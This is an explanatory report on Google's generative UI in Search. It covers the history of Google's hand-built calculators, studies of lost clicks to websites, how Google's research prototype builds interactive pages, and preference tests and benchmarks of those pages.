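# Google's generative UI in AI Overviews: how Search came to build interactive tools, and what that means for websites that offer them

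## Google Search before November 2025: links, built-in calculators and AI summaries

In generative UI, an AI model writes an answer's interface (its layout, controls and code) as well as its content. Google first put it into AI Mode, its separate conversational search, in November 2025. On 19 August 2026, Google announced in *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* (Verma, 2026) that generative UI had started to appear in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on the ordinary results page. A search for "ph scale" can now produce an interactive visual there. Many websites that offer calculators, converters or quizzes depend on that results page for visitors, and Google had been adding its own tools to it for more than twenty years.

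### What a results page is worth to a website

*Vertical Integration and Antitrust in Search Markets* (Chiou, 2016) describes two kinds of link on a Google results page. Advertisers bid for paid links and pay Google for each click. Unpaid links, called organic results, cost the site nothing, and Google's ranking decides their order. Each appearance of a link is an impression, and the click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. A site can therefore keep its ranking and still lose visitors if a smaller share of the people who see its link click on it.

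Many searches ended without a click even before AI summaries. In *Google the Gatekeeper*, Gleason, Hu and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to record the Google searches of 1,756 people between April and December 2020. After excluding searches that people immediately reworded and searches for a particular website, they analysed 477,485 results pages and found that 52.5% led to a click. About 30% of the clicks went to the item at the top of the page.

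Websites earn money from visits in different ways. Some rely on advertising. Google's case study *Omni Calculator* reports 200 million visits in 2023 and a staff of 70 for the company, an ad-funded publisher of free calculators. Others sell leads. NerdWallet, a US personal finance site, attracts people with articles and tools and needs to match them with banks, insurers and other financial partners. It reported credit card revenue of $26.5 million for the last quarter of 2025, down 24% on the year before, and attributed the fall mainly to weak organic search traffic, though its insurance revenue rose 13% in the same quarter. For software companies, a free converter or grader is often the first contact with a potential paying customer, as the journalist Matt Southern points out in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages*.

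All of these businesses rely on tool pages, meaning pages that people visit to use something on them. A single one can attract a lot of people. Ahrefs' *8 Websites Driving Insane Traffic Using… Calculators* has an estimate of 3.5 million visits from organic search for one calculator, which works out returns on regular mutual fund investments and belongs to the Indian site Groww. (Ahrefs sells search-traffic data, and this is its own modelled figure.)

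### The tools Google built by hand

Google added a calculator to its search box in August 2003, some months after the rival search engine AlltheWeb. A user could type 15*5+2, or 200 miles in kilometers, and get the result without visiting another site. Currency conversion followed in July 2005. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Currency Conversion* (2005) mentions that Yahoo and Ask Jeeves already had it. Google's features page in October 2005 covered both tools, along with physical constants.

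At first these features returned only a result. They started becoming interactive in 2011, when Google added a graph of past exchange rates to the currency answer, along with a box for changing the amount without a new search (Softpedia, 2011). In July 2012 Google added a full on-screen calculator and dropdown menus for unit conversion, according to *Google adds calculation tools to math search results* (2012).

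The mortgage calculator matters more to website owners, because people who want one are often about to take out a large loan. Pete Meyers of the marketing software firm Moz spotted a test version in late 2014. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Mortgage Calculator Answer Box* (2014) quotes his warning that home-finance sites had "better take note". Google launched the calculator in the United States on 3 February 2015. According to VentureBeat, the user set a loan amount (the default was $100,000), an interest rate and a repayment period, and Google showed the monthly payment and the total cost. Users could also ask questions in words, such as how much they could borrow at $200 a month. Google later added a down payment and property taxes.

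The basic loan calculator uses a textbook formula. For a loan *P*, a monthly interest rate *r* and *n* monthly payments, each payment is *Pr* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*), which for $100,000 at 5% a year over 30 years comes to about $537. Google could offer this without anyone else's data, but its staff had to decide that the need was common enough, design the form, code the formula and specify which queries should bring it up.

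It is a templated tool because people build the interactive element in advance and the search engine fills it with data when someone enters a relevant query. According to Bernstein, Teevan and colleagues (2012), in *Direct Answers for Search Queries in the Long Tail*, the main constraint is that people have to write each type of answer by hand, so search engines only cover popular needs. Chilton and Teevan, in *Addressing People’s Information Needs Directly in a Web Search Result Page*, found almost a hundred types of built-in answer in a week of August 2010 logs from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Among the 15 types they studied closely, two, local phone listings and news, made up 89% of the volume. The triggers (the conditions under which the system shows an answer) were also brittle. For example, "weather boston" brought up the forecast, but "what's the weather?" did not.

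A generated interface, the single page or tool that generative UI produces for one query, needs none of this preparation. The model writes the form and the formula when the question arrives, so nobody has to foresee that someone will want to compare, say, two particular loans with an overpayment in year three. But nobody has checked that calculator before the user sees it, whereas Google's staff could test the 2015 mortgage tool once and then serve the same code to everybody. For websites that offer tools, the wider range of calculations is probably the bigger change. When Google built its tools by hand, it left thousands of less common calculations to these sites because no single one justified the work.

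### What happened to sites that offered the same thing

Site owners expected Google's mortgage calculator to badly hurt their traffic. In *Google Launches A Mortgage Calculator, Take That Publishers!* (2015), Search Engine Roundtable complained that Google had taken away a huge search phrase for the industry. Nobody seems to have published a count of the visits that mortgage sites lost. Years later, in *Google Upgrades Its Built-In Mortgage Calculator With New Features*, Southern was still wondering how much traffic banks and the property site Zillow were losing. The effects that have been measured are those of related Search features, and how well they apply to calculators is a matter of judgement.

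The nearest match is the currency converter in the Bing logs. Chilton and Teevan found that when it appeared, people clicked on ordinary results only about two-thirds as often as they did on average across the 15 answer types. When a dictionary definition appeared, they clicked less than a third as often as average. People rarely clicked on the two answers themselves either, and the researchers concluded that users had got what they wanted from the results page and that the answers appeared to be "cannibalizing" clicks. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it compares currency queries with queries about golf and horoscopes, which people may treat differently whether or not an answer appears.

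Gleason and colleagues paired searches with very similar wording, where one had produced a direct answer at the top of the page and the other an ordinary link, and then adjusted for the remaining differences. Direct answers lowered the share of results pages with a click by 12.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 17.1). Before matching and adjustment, the gap was 37 points, so most of it came from the kind of query that triggers direct answers. Featured snippets, which are extracts from a web page that Google has placed above that page's own listing since 2014, lowered that share by 6.5 points.

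Twelve points is still a lot when only about half of all results pages lead to a click. But the estimate rests on 345 matched pairs from a much larger set. It also averages over different kinds of direct answers (answer boxes, dictionary entries, and finance and sports widgets), so it may be too high or too low for a calculator. The extension ran on Chrome and Firefox, and the researchers suspect the effect is stronger on phones.

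Flight search is the best-studied case of Google offering a working tool in competition with websites. In late 2011, Google began to show fares from its own comparison service, Google Flights, in a module among the search results. Edelman and Lai (2016), in *Design of Search Engine Services*, compared users who saw the module with users who made similar searches but did not see it. When the module appeared, clicks on paid listings rose by more than half and clicks on organic listings fell by about the same amount. This hurt travel sites because visits shifted from free links to links they had to pay for.

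Chiou, who used searchers on Yahoo and Bing as a comparison group, also found that rival travel agencies lost clicks on general flight searches. But clicks to other sites on restaurant searches rose after Google bought the restaurant guide Zagat in 2011 and put its ratings into the results. She suggests that a fare gives travellers what they came for, while a rating makes diners want to read more reviews. If she is right, built-in calculators should reduce clicks to other sites as fares did, because someone who has learned the monthly payment on a loan has little reason to calculate it again elsewhere.

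Google removed the Flights module from results in the European Economic Area in March 2024 to comply with new EU competition rules. Calzada, Duch-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Who benefits from Google's SERP*, compared traffic in France, Germany, Italy and Spain with traffic in Britain and the United States, where nothing had changed. Organic search visits to low-cost airlines rose by 14 to 28% on desktop computers and by 8 to 22% on phones. Smaller comparison sites gained up to 28.9%, while the biggest, such as Skyscanner, had no measurable gain. Removing the module doesn't explain all of the increase, because Google added new blocks of links to airlines and comparison sites at the same time. Still, the sites that benefited were mostly those that few people would have visited directly.

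Calculator websites survived all of this. Omni Calculator had its 200 million visits twenty years after Google's first calculator. Google picked the company as a success story to promote its advertising products, so it is weak evidence about the typical site. But Omni's calculators cover what the case study calls "even the most surprising topics", which Google's hand-built tools never did.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

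AI Overviews began as the Search Generative Experience, an experiment that Google opened to volunteers in May 2023. Google renamed it and launched it for users in the United States in May 2024. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the system produces a summary. Google runs several related searches across subtopics and data sources, a technique it calls query fan-out, and a Gemini model writes the summary from the results. While writing, the model looks for further pages that support the text, so the links beside an overview can include sites that are not among the ten ordinary results. The summaries' dependence on web pages became clear within days of the launch, when an overview recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza and people traced the advice to an old forum post.

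A site can thus gain an impression from an overview that it would not otherwise have had, but the person may not visit the site, because the summary may already contain what they wanted. Sites also get no direct payment for being a source. Heinzl (2024), in *Google begins wide rollout of ads in AI overview search results*, reported that a Google spokesperson said the company would not share its advertising revenue with the publishers it cites.

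Google says it shows an AI Overview when a summary would add something to the ordinary results. Often none appears; Rijo cites an earlier count by the data firm Semrush that found overviews on about 13% of results pages, a share that has grown since. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, users cannot turn the feature off, but after each search they can select a "Web" filter that shows only text links.

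AI Mode, which Google introduced in 2025, gives users a written response instead of a ranked list and lets them ask follow-up questions. It also uses query fan-out and links to web pages. People can choose AI Mode instead of ordinary search, or enter it by typing a follow-up question under an AI Overview, which keeps the context of the first search.

By May 2026, AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Fortune (2026), and AI Mode had more than 1 billion, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). Someone who sees one overview a month counts as much as someone who sees fifty, so the ratio between the two figures is a poor guide to how many searches each feature handles.

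For a tool page, how people reach Google's AI features probably matters more than how many do. People who open AI Mode have already decided to ask an AI, so a calculator site was perhaps never going to get their visit. But someone who types "mortgage calculator" into the ordinary search box can get an AI Overview without choosing to use AI, changing a habit or even knowing that the feature exists. Until recently, that search led to a list with the site's link on it. An overview now usually goes at or near the top of that list, where the largest share of clicks used to fall. Google's older calculators also reached people through ordinary searches, but they covered only the few dozen needs that Google had thought worth building for. Generative UI in AI Overviews has no such limit on the tools it can offer, though a query still has to trigger it. As of August 2026, Southern noted in Search Engine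 Journal, Google had not said which types of query bring up a generated interface or how often one appears.

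## November 2025: how Google's system builds an interface for a query

Generative UI reached the public on 18 November 2025, the day Google released Gemini 3 Pro, then its most capable model. In Search, it was at first open only to people in the United States who paid for Google AI Pro or Google AI Ultra, according to *Google Search with Gemini 3* (Reid, 2025), the launch post by the head of Google Search. They had to go into AI Mode and choose "Thinking" from a menu of models. The option's full label was "Thinking: 3 Pro reasoning and generative layouts", according to 9to5Google's *Google launches Gemini 3 with state-of-the-art reasoning, ‘generative UI’ for responses, more*. So generated interfaces did not appear on the ordinary results page.

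### Layouts and working tools

In AI Mode, generative UI usually produces a custom layout. Reid explains that Gemini 3 analyses the question and builds a response from visual elements such as images, tables and grids. It adds a working tool, which it codes on the spot, only when it detects that one would help the user understand the topic. Reid's examples include a simulation of the three-body problem (how three objects move under one another's gravity) in which the user can change the variables, and a calculator for comparing two loans.

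Only the coded tools do what a tool page does. A well-arranged table of loan terms may save someone from reading an article, but it can't calculate their monthly payment.

On the same day, Google released two related experiments in the Gemini app, its chatbot. "Visual layout" presents an answer like a magazine spread, with photos and modules that let the user adjust the result. The example in Google's *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app* is a three-day itinerary for Rome. In "dynamic view", Gemini designs and codes an interface from scratch, such as a gallery of Van Gogh's paintings that puts each in the context of his life. Some users initially got only one, because Google wanted to compare the two.

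Google's *Use visual layout or dynamic view in Gemini Apps* says that visual layout takes existing images from approved web sources, while dynamic view can create new ones, which count towards the user's daily limit. Users have to switch on either view by hand, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini’s generative UIs are the future of ‘there’s an app for that’*. They therefore choose when to have a generated interface in the app, whereas in AI Mode the model determines this once they have selected "Thinking".

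### The parts of the prototype

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google by adding three things to Gemini 3 Pro: a server that gives it access to other services, a long set of written instructions, and a series of post-processors, which are small programs that repair or complete the model's code before the user sees it. Google's researchers have also published an example of the instructions and a list of post-processors, both from an early research prototype. Google has not published the design of the version in Search.

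The prototype takes the open-ended approach described in Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?*, in which the model writes raw code and the browser runs it. This is why it can produce a tool that nobody planned for. The most cautious approach in the guide has the model only pick from a fixed library of components built by developers. In a less restrictive approach, the model returns a structured description of cards, lists and widgets, which the app then draws. Google Cloud warns that raw code carries significant security risks, since an attacker might get the model to write something malicious, and that the styling may be inconsistent.

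The server's main services are web search and image generation. Search results can go back to the model, which uses them to write a better page. Other material can go directly to the user's browser, which saves time. In the published example, the model writes an image tag whose address contains either a search phrase or a description of a picture to generate. The browser requests the image from the server when it loads the page, so the image doesn't pass through the model.

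This saves work for the model, but the image generator has no information about the rest of the page. If a children's story has the same alien in six pictures, the model has to describe the alien in full six times, or the alien may change colour between pages. The researchers' example describes a green alien, three feet tall, with three eyes and short silver clothes.

The written instructions are a system prompt, text the model receives before the user's request. The published example is about 3,000 words long. It opens with a general philosophy, followed by sample requests, planning steps and a technical manual, which takes up most of the length. The system also fills in the current date and, if the user shares it, their location.

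The system is meant to build something interactive whether or not the question calls for it. The researchers told the model to avoid "walls of text" and to answer even a question about the time with a working clock. Someone who searches for "ant colony" should get a simulation of ants looking for food, with sliders for the number of ants and the amount of food. A question about Barack Obama's family should produce a family tree or timeline that the user can explore.

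### A jogging route in Singapore

One sample request in the prompt is from someone who will be staying at the InterContinental hotel in Singapore and wants a sightseeing jog of up to 10 kilometres. The prompt also specifies what the finished page should contain. With the prompt's other rules and the list of post-processors, this is enough to follow the request through the system.

Before writing any code, the model has to interpret the request and decide whether to search. Here it needs to, because the hotel is a specific place and the model might get its location wrong. The model then chooses a concept for the page. The researchers ruled out a list of sights, which would answer the question but not very well, and asked for an interactive map.

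Next, the model must work out what information and pictures the page needs, then search for them. For the jogging route, it must look up the hotel's coordinates and find popular sights nearby, with their details and coordinates. The researchers expect it to search in several rounds when one search depends on the result of another. For a user travelling to a conference, for example, the model should find out where the conference is and then search for that location.

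After getting the results, the model lists about a dozen possible features and discards any that are weak or that it couldn't verify. It is supposed to build all the rest. In this case, the required features include markers for the sights and controls for choosing or highlighting a route, while current weather is optional.

The model then writes the whole page as a single document in HTML, the code that structures web pages. The document also contains the page's styling and the JavaScript code that makes buttons and sliders work. For the jogger, the code has to centre a Google map, place the markers and draw one to three routes that start and end near the hotel. Each route is a polyline, a series of coordinates joined by straight segments. For pictures of the sights, the model writes search phrases into the image tags. The prompt gives "Intercontinental Singapore hotel facade" as an example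 of a picture to look up rather than generate, because an image generator would probably invent the wrong building.

The routes must also stay within the 10-kilometre limit, and the prompt leaves the model to work out how. The simplest method is to add up the straight-line distances between neighbouring points. But streets bend, so a route measured this way at 9.5 kilometres could easily be more than 10 on foot. A service that plans routes along real paths would be more reliable. A user might not be able to tell from the map which method the model had chosen.

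At this stage the map still doesn't work. Google Maps requires a key, a code that identifies whoever is using the service, and the model has only written a stand-in for it. One post-processor replaces the stand-in with the real key. Another fixes common mistakes in the code that calls services such as Maps. The remaining ones have no special connection to maps:

- Several repair faults in the JavaScript or in the page's styling, which relies on a widely used toolkit called Tailwind.
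- One makes sure that special characters, such as quotation marks, don't break the HTML.
- One removes citations that the model has wrongly placed in the middle of JavaScript code.
- One deals with icons and similar files that the model refers to but that don't exist.
- One inserts a script that detects errors in the user's browser and reports them.

These post-processors mostly repair code. None on the list measures the route or compares the markers with the search results, so a page can pass through all of them and still give the jogger a 12-kilometre route.

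Something similar happened in a test of dynamic view, which Leviathan and colleagues say is built on their system. Android Authority's *Gemini's Dynamic View is great, just don't use it for every prompt* (2025) describes a request for a week's itinerary on Gran Canaria. Gemini produced a page with several tabs, including a map of all the stops. But when the reviewer clicked the button for a place, the map neither zoomed in nor highlighted it. A button like this may fail without causing an error that a program could detect, so automatic repairs of this kind would probably miss it.

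### What the pages cannot do

The prompt also requires all of the page's code to run within the page itself and forbids the code from accessing any surrounding page. This is a sensible precaution when nobody has reviewed the code, but it also means that a generated interface can't easily act as part of a larger application.

The page is not allowed to store anything in the browser. Websites often save a visitor's settings or earlier entries there, so a savings planner built under this rule would have no record of last month's figures. Users can ask for changes, and the model should modify the existing page instead of starting again.

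The model also may not include placeholder functions. If a button would need a service that isn't available, the model must leave the button out rather than show an example of what it would do. This presumably rules out a button on the jogging page that sends the route to a sports watch, or a "get a quote" button on a loan calculator that isn't connected to a lender.

Images from search are small thumbnails that would blur if the model stretched them across the page. The image generator has trouble with complicated diagrams, graphs and long text, so the researchers told the model not to request such images. The model has to make charts and simulations with code. It can also add sound, using the browser's speech function to read text aloud or a music library for background music and effects. Apart from such named libraries, it may not load outside files.

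A budgeting service with accounts and saved records needs much of what the prompt forbids, while a unit converter needs almost none of it. But most of these restrictions are sentences in a prototype's prompt, and Google could remove the ban on browser storage by deleting a line. The restrictions are therefore good evidence of what the prototype would produce, but weak evidence of what Google will be able to offer in a few years.

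### The rule that facts must come from search

The prompt is strictest about facts. When a request concerns a specific person, place, organisation, brand or event, or needs dates, statistics or current information, the model must search rather than rely only on its training. Search results must directly support every factual claim on the page, and making something up or skipping a required search counts as a "critical failure". The model should also check anything that may have changed recently, such as whether a place is still open.

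This rule probably helps, but it is only an instruction, which the model can fail to follow. The published post-processors don't include a fact-checker, and Leviathan and colleagues acknowledge occasional inaccuracies in the output.

The rule leaves another gap for calculators, because it covers factual claims and a formula isn't obviously one. The researchers allow the model to write its own logic where outside data isn't applicable, such as for a clock. Under these instructions, the model would have to get today's average mortgage rate from search but could write the repayment formula from memory. This is unlikely to matter for a standard loan, since the formula will have appeared many times in Gemini's training data. The risk of a mistake is higher for calculations that depend on local rules or a choice between methods, and users are least likely to notice mistakes in these.

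Android Authority's reviewer also asked for a diet and training plan, and Gemini put a calculator at the top of the page. It took the reviewer's weight, height and activity level and returned daily amounts of calories, protein, fat and carbohydrate. The reviewer was happy with it, which is some evidence that the tool worked but little evidence that the numbers were right, because people who need a calorie calculator usually can't check its results in their heads.

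### A minute or two

The research version took a minute or two to generate a page, according to Search Engine Journal, and streaming cut the wait by about half. With streaming, the system sends the page to the browser while the model is still writing it, so the user can start reading before the page is finished.

The delay occurs because the model has to plan the page, run its searches and then write a complete document, including all the code. It has to do much of this again for every follow-up, because the researchers told it to return the full page each time, even if the user only wanted a small change. A smaller model would be quicker. In *Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite*, Shin, Eslami and Sewak (2025) describe a separate Google prototype in which a model generates each screen of a simulated computer. They chose a fast model because slow responses would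 have spoiled the effect.

Dynamic view was about as slow as the research version. Android Authority's reviewer reports waits of up to 90 seconds, sometimes longer, and advises against using it for simple questions such as the time in New York. Gemini would eventually show the time, but would probably add the weather and the time in several other cities. The published prompt specifies a very similar response to the same question, so dynamic view may well have run on similar instructions.

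The prototype can take a minute or more to build an interface. In that time, someone who wants to convert pounds to kilograms could open a website, get the answer and leave. Raters in Google's own test strongly preferred generated interfaces to plain text, but they didn't have to wait for them. The delay matters less for an elaborate request, such as a simulation or a comparison of unusual loans, because finding a suitable website could take as long.

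### What Google has said about the version in Search

None of these times applies directly to Search. Search Engine Journal notes that Google's researchers gave no figures for how long generation takes there. Leviathan and colleagues say generative UI is integrated into AI Mode, but not how much of the prototype Google kept.

AI Mode must work differently from the prototype in at least one way. The prototype's prompt pushes the model to build an interactive application for every request, while Reid says AI Mode adds a tool only when the model detects that it will help. Either Google rewrote the prompt for Search or another step decides when to use it.

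Two members of the Search team outlined how the system works in a Google podcast on 18 December 2025. PPC Land's *Google deploys Gemini 3 in search with model designed interfaces* quotes Robby Stein, who leads product for Search, as saying that early pages all looked different from one another. To fix this, the team gave the model guidelines similar to those a new designer gets when joining a company. Stein describes telling the model to consider a graph for certain kinds of information and giving it a graphing library and styles to use. He says Gemini 3 can follow written rules like these, whereas earlier models needed extra training to learn them.

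Rhiannon Bell, the design lead for Search, explains that designers used to create static layouts and now write down the reasoning behind them. For example, they ask the model to consider whether information is primary or secondary before it chooses a size. In December 2025 the team was still working out how to judge the results, and one idea was to write separate instructions for checking a page's visual quality. Bell also treats the delay as a design problem. Search puts an overlay where visuals will appear, so that users know something is coming.

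All of this is compatible with both the prototype, which Leviathan and colleagues say Google could configure to give every result the same style, and a more restricted system that relies on ready-made parts. In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* described Search as "assembling components" such as tables, graphs and simulations in real time, which sounds closer to the restricted system. But Reid wrote in the launch post that Gemini codes custom simulations and tools, and a library of parts can't contain every simulation people might ask for. Google probably combines the two approaches, supplying standard parts like graphs and having the model write new code when nothing suitable exists.

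## What Google's own test of generated interfaces found

When Google launched generative UI in November 2025, its researchers published a test of how much people liked the interfaces it generated. Leviathan and colleagues compared them with pages made by hired developers, the top Google result for the same query and ordinary chatbot answers. People liked the developers' pages best and the generated interfaces second, well ahead of the search result and the chatbot answers. Search Engine Journal cites the preference for generated interfaces over the top search result to argue that Google could compete with tool pages. But the test only measured preference, and hardly any of its search-style prompts were for the kind of tool those pages offer.

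### Five answers to each prompt

The researchers used two sets of prompts. They drew 100 queries at random from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and removed eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. They then chose another 100 prompts themselves to represent people looking for information. For each of the 192 prompts, they gathered five answers:

- a web page that a hired developer made for the prompt
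- a generated interface
- the website at the top of Google's results
- a language model's answer in Markdown, the simple formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) that most chatbots use
- a language model's answer in plain text

Two raters judged each pair of answers, and each rater could prefer either answer or stay neutral. The pages had loaded in advance, so the ratings did not reflect the wait for a generated page.

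Using only the top search result probably makes the web look worse than it is. A rater saw a single page, whereas someone using Google can choose from a list. Most clicks in Gleason and colleagues' data went to something other than the top item. Some prompts also asked for things no existing website could offer, such as a home page for the user's new esports team.

### What the developers had to work with

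The developers' pages form a dataset called PAGEN, which Google created so that others could run similar comparisons. Google contacted 34 freelancers through the hiring platform Upwork, looking for design experience and good recommendations, and 18 took the job. Each made 5 to 20 pages. Google paid $100 to $130 per page, and each page took about three to five hours.

Each developer had an afternoon and could use any tools, including AI for research, writing, images and code, while the model worked alone for a minute or two. Google declined to answer questions about the prompts, so the developers had to guess what someone might want from "green things" or "Ågesta Beach guide".

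Google gave the developers and the model much the same instructions, such as putting interactivity first, but the people who made the top search results had no such instructions. If raters like pages in this style, they would prefer both the developers' pages and the model's to ordinary websites, whatever the quality of the information.

Search Engine Journal points out that the developers' pages weren't mature, highly refined tools. A company like Omni Calculator can improve the same calculator for years, so matching a freelancer's first version is easier than matching one of its calculators.

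### How often raters preferred the generated page

| Generated interface compared with | Prompts | Raters preferred the generated interface | Neutral | Raters preferred the other page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top search result | LMArena | 90% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Top search result | Information-seeking | 73.5% | 7.5% | 19% |
| Developer's page | LMArena | 35.3% | 14.7% | 50% |
| Developer's page | Information-seeking | 30% | 14.5% | 55.5% |

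The 73.5% figure is a better guide to Search than the 90% figure, which has had the most attention. People wrote the LMArena prompts for chatbots (one was "Hi, what is a good recipe for a potato soup?"), and a search engine may not find a good match for a request phrased that way. The researchers also think the difference in prompts explains why search results did better on the second set.

The 73.5% comes from about 200 ratings, two for each of 100 prompts. The standard error is √(0.735 × 0.265 / 200), or about 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 80%. This assumes that the ratings are independent, but two people who look at the same pair of pages will often agree. If they always agreed, there would effectively be 100 ratings and the margin of error would grow from 6 points to almost 9, which would still leave the top search result far behind.

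The comparison with the developers is less clear-cut. On the LMArena prompts, the developers led by 14.7 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points if the ratings are independent and 19 if they aren't, so the two could be close to level on that set. On the information-seeking prompts, the lead was 25.5 points, which is too large to attribute to chance under either assumption.

The researchers describe their results as "at least comparable in 50% of cases" to the experts' work. They calculate the 50% by adding the neutral verdicts to the wins on the LMArena prompts (35.3% plus 14.7%). The same sum for the information-seeking prompts is 44.5%.

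The researchers also converted the comparisons into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If two formats have scores *A* and *B*, the first should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)) of their comparisons. On the LMArena prompts, generated interfaces scored 1736.2 and top search results scored 1352.2. With that 384-point gap, generated interfaces should win about 90% of the time, which matches the direct comparison.

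On the information-seeking prompts, the developers' pages scored 1821.5, generated interfaces 1727.3, top search results 1424.3, Markdown 1385.5 and plain text 1141.4. These are Elo scores, which average 1500 in both of the researchers' tables for this set, so a score is meaningful only relative to the others in the same comparison.

The Markdown result is probably the most important one for websites. On the information-seeking prompts, raters preferred the top search result to a Markdown answer, the conventional chatbot format, by 60% to 36%. They preferred a generated interface to a Markdown answer by 90.5% to 6.5%. So raters usually preferred an existing web page to an AI answer unless the AI built an interface. They also preferred search results to generated interfaces 19% of the time, but to the developers' pages only 4% of the time. Perhaps the model's pages vary more in quality and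 a few are very poor, though the percentages alone can't confirm that.

### Better models and longer instructions

The researchers ran the same system on several of Google's models, and each generation did better than the one before. According to Search Engine Journal, 29% of outputs on the LMArena prompts had errors with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none did with Gemini 3. Part of the improvement may come from model size, because Flash models are Google's smaller, faster ones.

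Finding no errors in 92 prompts also doesn't rule out a low error rate. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of that size would still show no errors about 6% of the time. At the scale of Google Search, even a 1% rate would mean many broken pages.

A second experiment measured how much the long system prompt contributes. On the information-seeking prompts, the full system prompt had an Elo score of 1551, a minimal one 1488, and the full one without its "philosophy" section 1460. That section has instructions to build interactive applications and check facts. By the Elo formula, the full system prompt should win against the minimal one about 59% of the time. This is a modest gain for 3,000 words of instructions, so most of the ability seems to come from the model.

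Removing only the philosophy section from the prompt lowered the score more than removing almost everything, which is odd. The 28-point gap between these two weaker prompts could easily be chance, since it predicts only a 54% win rate for the better one. If the difference is real, the model may have been following pages of technical rules with little idea of what they are for.

### A similar test at Stanford

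Google evaluated its own feature, so an independent comparison is useful. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a different system at Stanford University, described in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, using Claude 3.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The system plans how the user will move through the interface, writes the code using ready-made parts such as clocks and calculators, and then revises the page for up to five rounds. This can take several minutes.

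The researchers had Claude write 100 test queries across ten subjects, and paid people to compare the generated interface with a chatbot's text. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The interface beat Claude's text by 84% to 12%, and text from OpenAI's GPT-4o by 69% to 30%. The first result somewhat overstates the interface's advantage, because Claude had added a separate document or tool to 26% of its chat answers and the researchers removed these additions. Preferences also depended on the subject. People chose the generated interface for 93.8% of data analysis queries but only 50% of those on advanced AI and machine learning.

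The lead was smaller when people supplied their own questions. The researchers asked 76 participants for five queries each that they would typically put to a chatbot, then had them compare the two kinds of answer. Participants preferred the generated interface for 50.8% of the 380 queries and the chat for 41.1%. About 30% of participants strongly favoured the interface, choosing it at least four times out of five, and 18% strongly favoured chat. Google's raters judged prompts that other people had written, so its figures may also overstate how much users would like a generated interface for their own questions. But Claude 3.7 is an older model than Gemini 3, and a newer one might have done better.

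Chen and colleagues also collected the raters' reasons. Of the comments about credibility or professionalism, 86.5% favoured the generated interface, even though many raters thought both answers were reasonable. The researchers attribute this preference to the clear layout and polished formatting. Good design is an advantage for a calculator, but it could also lead people to trust a number that nobody has checked.

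### Hardly any of the prompts ask for a tool

Google published all 100 information-seeking prompts, and none is a request for a calculator or a unit converter. The closest is "is 897 prime?", which a website with a prime-number checker could answer. Another is a request for a translation into French.

Eight more are requests for something to use or play with: a colouring app, a drawing game, a typing game, an "emoji modeler", a robot boxing game, a maze generator and solver, billiards with the planets, and an interactive model of the solar system. "Tower of hanoi", a puzzle, and "Ising model", a simple model of magnetism, might count too. The rest are mostly requests for information, advice or pictures. Fourteen are for the history of something and eight are for help with a trip.

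On a generous count, about a dozen prompts resemble tasks people visit a tool page for, and they account for about 24 of the 200 ratings. The overall figure of 73.5% is consistent with almost any result on those 24.

Generated interfaces would probably have a smaller lead over calculators that websites already offer. Many of the prompts lead to articles, shops or encyclopaedia entries, and a page with buttons and animations has an obvious advantage over these. The top result for "mortgage calculator" already has a form that updates as the user types. A generated version would need some other advantage, such as a feature for an unusual loan.

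The other limitation is that raters only said which page they preferred. They didn't have to complete a task with it, and the researchers didn't measure whether its facts and formulas were right. The count of output errors doesn't measure this either, because code can run without errors and still calculate the wrong result. On a 30-year loan of $100,000 at 5%, for example, rounding the monthly interest rate from 0.417% to 0.4% would lower the monthly payment shown from $537 to about $525, and the page would look just as good.

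### Whether the tools work

It's hard to prove that an interface is good, even when people design it. Conklin, Capra and North (2026) note in *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* that user studies are expensive and slow, and still leave doubt about how easy an interface is to learn or how well it prevents mistakes. It is cheaper to run automated browser tests, in which a program opens a generated page, clicks and types, and checks what happens.

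In *MiniAppBench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, the model behind Google's prototype. They gave it and 15 other models 500 tasks that came from real requests on a large commercial platform, though a language model had rewritten or varied most of them. An AI agent then used each page the models built, read its code and scored it from 0 to 1 on how well it met the user's intention, on its structure and on its behaviour. A page passed only if all three scores were at least 0.8.

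Gemini 3 Pro passed 27.5% of the tasks, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, passed 45.5%. In the tools category, which includes schedulers and calculations, Gemini passed 13.6% and GPT-5.2 about 50%. That category has 57 tasks, so Gemini's figure could easily be ten points too low. One of the failures was a simulator that was meant to cover a week of choices but stopped after five days.

These numbers are far worse than Google's zero errors, but the two tests differ in several ways. Zhang and colleagues removed trivial requests and deliberately kept many hard ones. Gemini passed 62% of the easy tasks and under 2% of the hard ones. A basic loan calculator would presumably count as easy. The models also got a short standard prompt instead of Google's instructions, and their pages had to work offline. The judge was itself a Gemini model, though it agreed with human experts on about nine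 verdicts in ten.

Newer models have the same gap between pages that load and pages that work. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, report results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, on a benchmark of 101 website requests. Every site started. But when an agent ran 647 checks, such as performing an action and comparing the result with the expected one, Gemini scored 53.2%, with half marks for partial success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 59.3%.

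*HTMLCure* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 400 tasks with 6,000 fixed browser tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.9 out of 10 for rendering but passed 37% of the tests. This benchmark may be too harsh. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, passed 35.4%, yet on tasks from MiniAppBench the same researchers found that it averaged 48.2 out of 100 and Gemini averaged 80.5. Fixed tests probably reject some pages that a person would be happy with.

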